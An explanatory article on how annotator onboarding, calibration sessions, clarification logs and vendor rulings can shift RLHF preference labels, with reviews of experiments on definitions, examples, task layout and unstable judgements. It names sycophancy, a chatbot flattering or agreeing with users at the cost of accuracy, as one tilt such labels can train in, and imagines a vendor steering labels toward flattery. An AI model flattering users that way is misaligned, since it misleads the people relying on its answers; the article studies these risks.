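# How annotator training and calibration sessions can shift the labels used to train AI models

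## How do annotation vendors train workers and settle unclear cases?

An annotation vendor is a company that recruits, trains and manages people who judge the output of AI models. Its clients are the developers of those models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which train the models on these judgements. The better-known vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and GlobalLogic. Their annotators, whose job titles range from "rater" to "AI trainer", read a chatbot's answers and record which is better or what is wrong with them.

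A chatbot starts out as a model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, so developers turn the model into an assistant by collecting human comparisons of answers and training it towards the kind that people preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model picks up the annotators' sense of "better", along with any reading of the rules that their trainers taught them. When a whole workforce has learned the same reading, its labels move together, in a shared shift. The direction of the shift, its tilt, might be towards one political side or towards sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. A shared shift can happen without any annotator cheating or disagreeing with a colleague.

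### Preference pairs and the reward model

The basic unit of work is the preference pair, in which an annotator marks the better of two model answers to one prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparison suits people because they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators cannot mark a tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to "A beat B" before training. This label is only relative, since the annotator may have had to pick between two wrong answers or two right ones.

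The client uses these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. This is usually a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty. Training the chatbot on these scores then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The reward model usually receives the answers and the label without the annotator's reasons, so a label based on firm conviction counts the same as one based on a rule the annotator has just learned.

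### Who writes what

A project begins with guidelines, which are written rules and examples for annotators to follow. The client and vendor agree on them after signing the contract, according to Lambert, and they can cover corner cases and priorities in great detail. The guidelines are later supplemented with more worked examples, an FAQ, a qualification test with its answer key, and reviewers' comments on finished work. The vendor probably has the most say over this added material, though the split varies and outsiders rarely see it.

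Public evidence suggests that some guidance for workers comes from clients and some from vendors. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for clients, treats the FAQ and examples as parts of the client's instruction document. Surge AI had its own safety guidelines for workers, on subjects such as hate speech and medical advice, as Futurism reported after the magazine Inc. uncovered them. Scale AI kept its clients' project manuals in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

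Workers learn much of what is expected from examples. In Mercor's sample style guide, the "bad" answer to a question about managing stress tells the user to chill out and promises that all will be fine, so workers learn to treat breezy reassurance as a fault. Under "Language", the good and bad answers are identical, presumably because of a copying error. A worker who saw that page on a live project would have to ask someone what the difference was, and would get the view of whoever replied.

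Even careful guidelines leave unclear cases, meaning preference pairs for which the written rules allow annotators to choose either answer. Suppose a user who is sure that a business plan will succeed asks a chatbot about it. Answer A encourages the user and adds one mild caveat, while answer B lists the plan's flaws. The guidelines tell annotators to "be respectful, do not lecture" and to "be accurate". One annotator picks A because B sounds like a lecture, and another picks B because A leaves the user too optimistic, so they disagree even though both followed the guidelines.

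Putting the rules in order of priority can leave disagreements unresolved. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* has annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-off in writing. It defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's instructions and helps to solve the task. But when a user asks about launching a business, annotators can still disagree about which answer is more helpful, because some may think the task is to launch the business and others that it is to find out whether to launch it.

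Working guidelines contain the same tension. In Project Lily, an OpenAI programme, contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) quotes a leaked guide that asks for "helpful and accurate" assistance in an "appropriately warm" style. Other internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, but someone still has to decide how much warmth is appropriate when a user has a bad plan.

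### One project from start to finish

The following project is a composite of steps taken from Mercor, Lambert, and *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, an outline of the trade by the commentator Buteau. The ruling on the business plan and the related numbers are invented.

The client sends the vendor version 1.0 of the guidelines. The vendor recruits annotators and takes them through onboarding, which is the reading, practice and tests that a worker completes before labelling for the project. Trainers go over the examples and explain what the client wants. In the qualification test, candidates label pairs that already have an answer key, and those who match the key often enough join the project. If the test includes the business-plan pair, whoever wrote the key chose its label before any annotator discussed it.

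Annotators next produce pilot labels. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries, in which the first weeks are for calibration and the client expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Suppose forty annotators label the same trial set, and on the business-plan pair 22 choose B and 18 choose A. The vendor reasonably concludes that the guidelines are loose on this point and calls a calibration session, a meeting in which annotators compare their labels on the same items and settle on one reading of the guidelines. The annotators explain their choices, and one remarks that the user never asked for a list of flaws. The lead agrees and rules that if the user sounds committed and neither answer states a falsehood, annotators should prefer the one that respects the user's confidence. This ruling determines how they label such cases from then on.

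The lead had good reason to make some ruling, because without one the label on each such pair would depend on which annotator was assigned it, and the client would be paying for noisy labels. But the lead could have defended the opposite ruling just as well, and a reward model trained on the resulting labels would have learned to score frank criticism higher.

The lead enters the decision in the clarification log, a running record of questions about the guidelines and the decisions made. Mercor recommends keeping this log in a spreadsheet, which it calls a "clarification tracker". Annotators add their questions directly or through a form, and the vendor's and the customer's leads discuss them and report back. Mercor warns against leaving these decisions in a Slack channel because newcomers then struggle to catch up.

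The ruling then goes from the log into the FAQ and version 1.1 of the guidelines. Mercor advises clients to number every version, even for minor changes, and to record which version the annotator used for each label. Without that record, a client may train a model on labels that follow abandoned rules, or a reviewer may penalise a worker for a label that was correct under the guidelines at the time.

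Reviewers, who are often annotators themselves, grade each worker's labels against a rubric, which lists criteria and describes each grade. Buteau describes other checks, including gold tasks (items with a known answer, which the vendor mixes into ordinary work) and adjudication by experts. Vendors then use the accepted and rejected work to update workers' scores and the rubrics. After the ruling, an annotator who keeps choosing B for confident users receives corrections and a lower score. New recruits learn the ruling during onboarding like any other rule, without hearing that 22 of the first forty people had judged the case the other way.

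Vendors publish little about how much of this the client can see, and Lambert counts collecting preference data well among the most opaque parts of RLHF. Several entries in the table are therefore inferences from how the work is done.

| Step | Does the client see it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Yes; it writes them or agrees them with the vendor | Documented |
| Onboarding | Perhaps the written material; seldom what trainers add aloud | Inferred |
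| Qualification test | The questions and key if it asks; otherwise only who passed | Inferred |
| Pilot labels | Yes, in the first weekly batches | Documented |
| Calibration session | Only if one of its own staff attends | Inferred |
| Ruling | Yes if its leads join the discussion; no if a vendor lead answers in a chat | Partly documented |
| Clarification log | Yes if the two companies share the file | Partly documented |
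| New guideline version | Normally, though a vendor may also issue its own supplement | Partly documented |
| Review of each worker | The labels that pass; seldom the comments to workers | Inferred |

A "yes" in the middle column can mean as little as one row in a shared spreadsheet. The business-plan ruling, for example, might be listed among several hundred others, alongside questions about British spelling and bullet points.

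### From a shared chat room to a specialist workforce

OpenAI worked closely with annotators on its early projects. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few annotators, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators received paid training, where they learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. The researchers kept those who worked quickly enough and agreed with them often enough. They also continued to do some of the labelling themselves as a check.

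For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, researchers used a screening test to select about forty contractors and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their instructions and chat room answers made their own preferences part of what the model learned. But the researchers who answered the questions also trained the model, so they had a fair chance of noticing when an answer turned out badly.

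Annotation projects have since grown much larger. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some of these contractors only review the work of others. Mercor's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They use detailed rubrics to grade AI performance on jobs such as drafting a legal brief. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the people such platforms place with AI developers, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more.

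Workers still settle some unclear cases informally, despite written procedures. Part of the reviewers' job in Cox's article is to catch colleagues who let a chatbot do their work. They are instructed to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", which leaves much to their discretion. Contractors post suspicious examples in Slack and ask one another whether an AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. These cases concern cheating rather than the quality of a chatbot's answers, but they show workers deciding how to apply a vague standard in the kind of channel that Mercor warns about.

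AI systems now grade answers alongside human annotators. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback instead of human preference data, and that nobody outside the leading developers knows how the latest models balance the two. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists, as with the business plan. A developer can also give the same rubric to a person and an AI grader, and a ruling added to that rubric would then shift the labels of both.

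### What workers report about their training

The fullest recent figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States conducted by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity between April and July 2025. Only 15% found their training highly effective, while 49% found it moderately effective and 36% not effective. Just over half said they receive no pay for time spent on qualification tests. At least several times a week, 46% get tasks for which they lack adequate training. The survey's headline figure, that 87% get such tasks "regularly", is too strong because it counts everyone who did not answer "never". The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

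The interviews and written comments are more informative about unclear cases. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described an accuracy target of 97%, measured against Google Docs that did not cover the range of answers workers had to rate. A worker at the vendor Telus said that training covered only ordinary tasks, although the employer scored workers every week. A fact checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions of the instructions "back to back". Workers in this position can hardly rely on the guidelines alone. They will turn to leads, reviewers and each other, so informal rulings matter more than the written procedure suggests.

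Ten current and former GlobalLogic employees who rated Google's AI products gave similar accounts to Varsha Bansal for a Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater started after less than a week of training. Another said that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to apply them consistently. In April 2025, GlobalLogic sent raters new guidelines that allowed a model to repeat a slur or other hateful language if the user had typed it first, so raters had to pass answers they would have failed a year earlier. Google maintained that its hate speech policy had not changed. If both accounts are right, the labels changed even though Google's policy, as Google understood it, did not.

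The same article gives a rare description of how raters settle disagreements. When two raters rated a case differently, they held a "consensus meeting" where, according to one worker, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway such a group. The worker's account is anonymous and concerns meetings of two, so it is weak evidence about calibration sessions in general. Google said that the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

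## What is wrong with the labels if every annotator is honest?

The annotators in the business-plan example did what the vendor asked when they followed the lead's ruling and preferred the more encouraging answer. If the client wanted a chatbot that points out flaws, the labels will train it toward encouragement instead, although no label breaks a written rule.

### Measuring a shared shift

Guidelines rarely determine the label for every preference pair, so they allow more than one reading. A reading is a way of applying the guidelines that labels every pair and follows the text wherever it is clear. The client had one reading in mind, and the vendor taught another. The size of the shared shift is the fraction of pairs that the two readings label differently.

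Suppose a project contains 10,000 pairs, of which 1,500 are unclear cases, and the two readings differ on 600. The shift is then 600 ÷ 10,000, or 6%. It could not have exceeded 15%, because both readings must follow the text on the other 8,500 pairs. The labels tilt towards flattery if the vendor's reading picks the more flattering answer in, say, 540 of the 600 pairs. If it picks the flattering answer in 300 and the blunter one in 300, the shift is still 6%, but there is no tilt towards flattery or bluntness.

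Training can shift labels more when the guidelines leave more open to interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five AI models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Telling models to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose, also reversed the verdict in some conversations. These were single, often lofty rules without worked examples, so a vendor's guidelines probably leave less room for interpretation.

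Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined preference pairs from two public safety datasets. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. On 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, and on others no principle favoured either answer. Either way, the annotator is free to choose. Where the principles agreed, the human label still went against them in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14–20% in the other. But the researchers picked the principles themselves, because neither dataset came with a full list, so these last figures are weak evidence that annotators broke their instructions.

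### Other ways for labels to go wrong

The usual remedy for more familiar labeling faults is to have more people label the same pair, but this doesn't correct a shift they all share.

| Fault | What happens | Do more annotators from the same vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | An annotator slips or gets tired | Yes, because slips seldom coincide |
| One worker's bias | An annotator's own views colour the labels | Usually, if colleagues hold other views |
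| Collusion | Annotators secretly agree on labels, perhaps to pass checks | Yes, if the extra annotators are not in on it |
| Falsified labels | Someone enters labels without judging the answers | Yes, if the extra annotators do the work |
| Shared shift | Annotators apply the reading they learned | No, because the extra annotators learned it too |

If three annotators each make a random mistake on 10% of pairs, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of pairs. If all three learned the same reading and the client did not intend it, the vote is wrong on every pair where that reading and the intended one lead to different labels.

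*Whose truth is it anyway* describes an experiment in the Netherlands, with a close replication in the United States, in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances. A vendor that happened to recruit mostly from one political camp could therefore produce labels that lean the same way, even if training had no effect. This would look much like a shift learned in training, but the remedy would be to recruit differently rather than to change the ruling annotators were taught.

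### Whose judgement does a label stand for?

The definition above uses the client's reading as the standard, which makes sense only if the client wants labels that express its own judgement. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might play. Coyne writes about developers rather than vendors, but each role also limits what a vendor may decide.

In the extension model, annotators extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to settle. They should answer as the developer would, and the developer may overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this group, since its researchers acknowledged passing on their own preferences. A vendor may rule on unclear cases, but only on the developer's behalf, and its ruling is right if the developer would have ruled the same way.

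In the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something it does not already know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medication is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. For factual questions, the vendor may choose qualified people and teach them how to check, but it should not dictate what they find. For questions of opinion, it should recruit people who resemble the community and not tell them how to answer, because that would replace the opinions the client is trying to measure. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under this model because its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The researchers also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' judgement with their own, though perhaps unavoidably.

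Under the authority model, annotators have a say because of who they are. If they fairly represent the public and the developer has agreed to respect their decisions, they are like a small legislature. The vendor may collect their votes but should not tell them how to vote. Coyne argues that nobody can consistently combine this model with extension, because calibrating annotators through worked examples, or removing those who disagree with the developer, takes away the independence that gave their decisions any authority.

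A single preference pair can raise more than one kind of question. In the business-plan case, how warm the chatbot should sound is a matter of style, which Coyne would mostly leave to the developer. Whether the plan has a fatal flaw is closer to a question of fact, but the lead's ruling settled both. On political controversies Coyne favours the authority model, so a vendor that rules on which political answer is "balanced" may be making a decision that even the client should not make alone.

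In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make a simpler distinction between descriptive annotation, which records what each worker personally thinks, and prescriptive annotation, which has everyone apply one belief set out in the guidelines. They consider neither better in general, but they warn that a project that never chooses between them ends up with labels that serve neither purpose well.

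They illustrated this by having 60 annotators mark 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty gave their personal view, and pairs of them agreed on 74% of posts on average. Agreement was 94% among another 20 who received detailed guidelines, but only 73% among the last 20, who received just a short definition of hate speech. So the short definition did little to replace personal judgement, while the detailed guidelines replaced most of it. In commercial work, much of that detail may come from the vendor's rulings.

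According to Röttger and colleagues, prescriptive annotation has the advantage that anyone can read the guidelines and object to the belief they contain. A lead's spoken ruling lacks this advantage until someone writes it down and shows it to the client. Calibration is normal and useful in prescriptive work, though it risks teaching annotators the wrong reading. In descriptive work, teaching annotators any common reading spoils the data, even if the client would have liked the result.

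### How interpretations reach annotators

The best evidence on how vendors fill these gaps comes from *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks observing work at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. The annotators labelled images rather than chatbot answers. When their labels differed, the Sofia company held "alignment meetings", which its founder described as a way to standardise everyone's understanding. In Buenos Aires, annotators took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to quality assurance, and finally to the client. Doubts could be resolved at any of these levels, so many never reached the client.

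This can involve a lot of guessing. A prospective client sent the Buenos Aires company video of a petrol station and asked it to count and classify the vehicles, without saying what the classes should be. The team debated whether an SUV was a car and worried about what the client expected. Its quality analyst said, "we try to guess what the client would value the most". A reviewer remembered an earlier project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

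Annotators may not notice that there is anything to interpret. Annotators in Sofia sorted faces by sex, age band and ethnicity, using a short list from the client. The annotator who managed the project found it easy and said that nobody had asked him a question about it. An empty clarification log may therefore not mean that the guidelines are clear.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extended this work to three online platforms in Venezuela, using 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents. An analyst at the Argentine vendor said that meetings for "criteria alignment" were held to make sure "that we all think in the same way". The vendor's managers helped its largest client write the instructions, and then answered workers' questions about them. Workers' concerns went through the same managers and hardly ever reached clients. On one platform, a worker who labelled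 hateful posts said that "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful by the client's standards, though a Latino would see it differently.

Some of the same staff appear in both papers, so the two do not amount to separate confirmations. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) offers some independent support. Its researchers spent 160 hours at two other annotation centres, where they sat in on regular debriefs about clients' new instructions. Preference data involves similar meetings. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that every annotator went through a calibration phase that included group debriefings to align how they interpreted the guidelines.

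Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators' personal biases matter less than the interpretations that clients and managers impose on them. Their observations support this for the projects they saw, but the imposed view was usually the client's, or the vendor's best guess at it. The fieldwork makes it plausible that annotators' labels shift together by accident, but it provides much less evidence about whether vendors push views of their own.

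### Is a permitted reading an error?

If a client complains that the annotators' labels all shifted the same way, the vendor could point to the contract and reply that the guidelines allowed its reading, the annotators applied it consistently, and the client could have written a clearer rule. As He and colleagues note, lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague deliberately so that others can adapt it to unforeseen circumstances. A client that does the same has arguably left the choice to the vendor and can hardly call the result a mistake.

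This defence is strong for any one ruling, and strongest when the client had never thought about the question. In that case the client had no intended reading to depart from, unless we count what it would have said if asked, and its own staff might have disagreed about that. The client also bears some blame if it saw the ruling in the log and let it stand.

The defence is weaker for the project as a whole. Under the extension model, the client pays for labels that match its intention, and the guidelines are only a way to convey that intention. The vendor's staff in Buenos Aires understood their job this way, which is why they tried to guess what the client wanted and had a way to ask. If a vendor could have asked about a common and important kind of case but chose a reading itself, it did part of its job badly, even if that reading was permissible.

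Many small rulings can also be evidence as a group, even if no single ruling is. Suppose a lead makes 20 rulings on unclear cases, each with a reasonable argument on both sides, and 18 favour the more flattering answer. If each ruling were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, at least 18 would favour flattery in only about one in 5,000 projects, so something other than chance probably produced the pattern.

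The lopsided record may have an innocent explanation. Leads follow their own precedents, so a single early decision can explain a dozen later ones. The client may also have wanted a warm chatbot, in which case 18 out of 20 is about right. Even though the vendor can defend every ruling, the record gives the client good reason to compare those rulings with how it would have decided the same 20 cases. A later section covers tests of this kind.

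### Intent or accident?

Suppose two vendors receive the same guidelines. A lead at one sincerely believes that the client wants encouragement, while a lead at the other chooses the same interpretation out of a desire for chatbots to flatter people. If their annotators learn this interpretation equally well, both vendors deliver the same labels, and no statistical test on those labels can distinguish the honest vendor from the dishonest one.

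Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that the deciding judgement may lie in the instructions, in a rule for breaking ties, or in the way a developer combines several people's labels, and that readers cannot tell which from the labels alone. Annotators could record the rule behind each choice, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that this is not part of the usual methods. Such a record would show which rule an annotator applied, but not why a lead had adopted it.

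Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as drafts of a ruling, messages between leads, or a decision to keep a question from the client. Such records are often incomplete. Miceli and colleagues found that the companies they visited mostly did not document who made decisions about labels or by what criteria. The Argentine vendor in Miceli and Posada did keep project files, partly as "insurance" in case a client complained, but these often recorded changes the client had requested. Some clients have little involvement in the annotation. For *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset, the researchers gave guidelines to a vendor that managed all of the annotation, and they had no direct contact with the workers.

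The client would have to correct the affected labels either way, but intent affects what else it should check. An honest misreading may be confined to one kind of case, whereas a lead with an agenda has probably looked for other chances to influence the labels.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an annotation vendor deliberately steering preference labels towards a political position or flattery against its client's wishes. The nearest example, xAI's onboarding document, came from a developer training its own workers. Miceli and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that the companies they studied had harmful intentions. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because confidentiality agreements cover much of this work and the labels would look the same whether or not any steering was deliberate.

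## Do the instructions given to annotators change the labels they give?

Instructions do change the labels annotators give, but the size of the change depends on which part of the instructions differs. Researchers have tested this by giving comparable groups the same items with different definitions, examples or questions. Labels usually change when annotators are told to look for something different, and change much less when the instructions explain the same idea at greater length. Most of the experiments concern hate speech and media bias, and only a few involve chatbot answers.

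### Changing the definition

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test, in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They had 354 people in the United States each read six news articles from a pool of 300 and rate, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias. The article pool and the screen were the same for everyone, but the definitions varied. For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote a short and a long definition of each of three concepts from earlier research, and randomly assigned each participant one of the six. One participant might read that linguistic bias means slanted word choice, another that it means grammar that obscures who did what, and a third that it means demeaning labels for people.

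The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under the word-choice definition, 3.40 under the grammar definition and 2.97 under the definition about demeaning labels. The widest gaps between definitions were smaller for the other types of bias, at about 0.3 points for gender bias and 0.2 for political and context bias.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Different concepts of the same bias lead to different ratings | Held for all four kinds of bias |
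| Longer definitions lead to different ratings | Held only for linguistic bias (3.50 for long definitions, 3.24 for short ones) |
| The definition affects how confident people feel | Held for the concept but not for length |
| People's politics and attitudes to gender matter less than the concept | Held; these effects stayed within 0.10 points |
| AI models react to the concept more strongly than people do | Held, except for one model on gender bias |

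The main result is in one sense unsurprising, since the three definitions of linguistic bias describe different things. But researchers use the same name for all three, and participants found them about equally clear. If a client's guidelines require annotators to mark down "biased language" without defining it, a trainer could teach any of the three definitions in good faith.

Longer definitions had only a weak effect, but they just explained and illustrated the concept in the short ones, and the researchers deliberately left out edge cases that might change how anyone interpreted it. A vendor's ruling on an unclear case, such as "Respect the user's confidence", does change the interpretation. It gives annotators a new criterion, so its effect is probably closer to that of a new concept than to that of a longer definition.

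For three of the four kinds of bias, ratings shifted more for articles with middling ratings than for clear-cut ones. Ratings of political bias shifted least. People given the same definition also agreed most about political bias, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, against 0.18 or less for the other three kinds. (Alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce.) People seem to already have a fairly settled idea of political slant that a paragraph of text does not change. This is mildly reassuring for a client worried about a political tilt, though spotting slant in an article is a different task from choosing the fairer of two chatbot answers.

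The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The differences between labels given under different definitions were mostly 1.3 to 4 times as large for the models as for people, while the models' stated confidence hardly varied. If a client gives the same rubric to people and AI graders, a ruling might therefore change the AI labels more than the human ones.

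An older experiment, by contrast, seems to show no clear effect from instructions. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and 31 saw no definition. Agreement was very low in both groups, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently improve it. People called 32.6% of tweets hate speech with the definition and 40.3% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

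The definition did affect whether participants thought Twitter should ban a tweet. Those without it wanted to ban 17.6% of the tweets, and those with it wanted to ban 32.6%. Participants with the definition gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in 96% of cases. They had just read what Twitter forbids, and many apparently adopted the rule as their own opinion. A definition can evidently shift labels without improving agreement between annotators.

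The low agreement fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that only their detailed guidelines made annotators agree more. Twitter's rule was a short definition that left annotators to decide most of the hard cases themselves.

### What annotators pick up from examples

Two studies from 2022 first drew attention to the examples in annotators' instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets, most of them collections of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. In an average dataset, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions followed a single simple pattern, such as opening with "How long", and so did about 60% of what the workers wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, compared with nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

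To test whether the pattern simply suited the task, the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, and the pattern became much rarer. However, these workers were writing text, and an annotator who only chooses between two answers has less opportunity to imitate examples.

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) studied a task closer to one of judgement. Workers read a text and the correct answer about it, such as a film review and its label "positive", and marked the words that supported the answer. The researchers tested seven versions of the instructions on 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. On the reviews, workers marked 21% of the words when told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. They marked 45% when the instructions were vague and the examples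 highlighted whole phrases. Another group, given the same vague instructions with examples that highlighted single words, marked 36%, so changing the examples alone made a difference of nine percentage points.

The examples did not make workers agree more with one another. The precise rule about removing words increased agreement, at least on the film reviews, but most of the findings about agreement did not replicate on the common-sense questions.

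Later experiments on task layout found that labels can change even when the definitions and examples stay the same. Wessel and colleagues also wrote long definitions with added examples, but these mostly had little effect. A plausible explanation for the difference from the 2022 results is that an example matters most when it gives annotators information the rule leaves out. Chiang and Lee's vague instructions did not specify whether to mark words or phrases, so workers took the answer from the examples. In the media-bias study, the definition had already explained the idea that the examples illustrated.

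### Changing the question or the screen

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues changed only the layout of the task, keeping the tutorial, definitions and examples the same. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts and had them label 3,000 tweets. When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators called 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hate speech. When they judged a whole batch for offensive language and then again for hate speech, the figures were 59.0% and 31.8%. Reversing the order of the two passes gave 54.4% and 33.5%. Perhaps people who see both questions at once tend to tick one box and move on. Models trained on labels from different layouts also made somewhat different predictions about the same tweets.

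Survey researchers take such details seriously. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on applying survey methods to labelling, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) advise putting definitions on the screen rather than behind a link. They also recommend shuffling the items for each annotator, because an annotator's judgement of one item can shift towards or away from the item before it.

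Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how the format of the task affects preference labels. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic preference dataset in two ways. In one task, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. The same person's scores and choices agreed only 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie in either task counts as agreeing with any result in the other.

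Part of that mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency, but the study cannot show how much because nobody did the same task twice. Annotators agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, so a client who looked only at agreement would not have seen that many individual labels depended on the format.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's preferences by training them. Participants compared short routes in a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, gaining and losing points. Everyone learned how the scoring worked. One group then learned to prefer the route that had collected more points so far, and another to prefer the route that showed better decisions, even if those decisions had not yet earned points. A control group learned neither rule. Each group had only ten people, but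 both trained groups moved clearly towards the rule they had been taught.

In another of their experiments, the screen showed a number for each route, either its points so far or a measure of how far it fell short of the best possible play. The researchers did not tell participants to use the number, but choices shifted towards it. Just rewording the question also shifted choices for some rules and some versions of the game. When people trained in one game went on to label another, the effect of training carried over for the simple points rule but not for the harder rule, perhaps because the harder rule had tired them out.

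The grid game experiment is useful because all the participants knew the same goal, and training changed how they turned it into a choice. Similarly, a vendor can teach annotators what "helpful" requires without disputing that answers should be helpful. The comparison is limited because a grid game is very different from a conversation about someone's business plan, and calculating points does not involve anyone's values.

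### Why value judgements are easy to move

Survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, partly because people often have no opinion ready when asked. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) brings together six decades of research on this. People tend to answer unfamiliar questions using whatever considerations come to mind first, which is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices about the same treatment.

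Annotators judging the reply to an overconfident founder may think first of the founder's feelings or savings. If the guidelines have just mentioned warmth, annotators will probably think of feelings sooner. The criteria allow either focus, since one annotator can take "helpful" to mean informative and another can take it to mean emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of such improvised answers in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies out of 100, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, also out of 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

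They then compared PluriHarms annotators who often contradicted themselves with those who seldom did. Leaving out the highly inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering also moved average ratings by over 13 points. In the analysis itself, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would probably move the overall average by about half as much. Part of the link between consistency and seeing more harm may also be arithmetic, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for contradiction.

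These figures measure how unstable the answers are, not whether annotators were steered. Nobody gave the two halves different instructions, and the verdicts flipped because the researchers changed whose ratings counted. Inattention may also explain some of the contradictions, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persist among people who pass attention checks. It is reasonable to suspect that a trainer could easily sway people whose answers are unstable, but this study did not test that.

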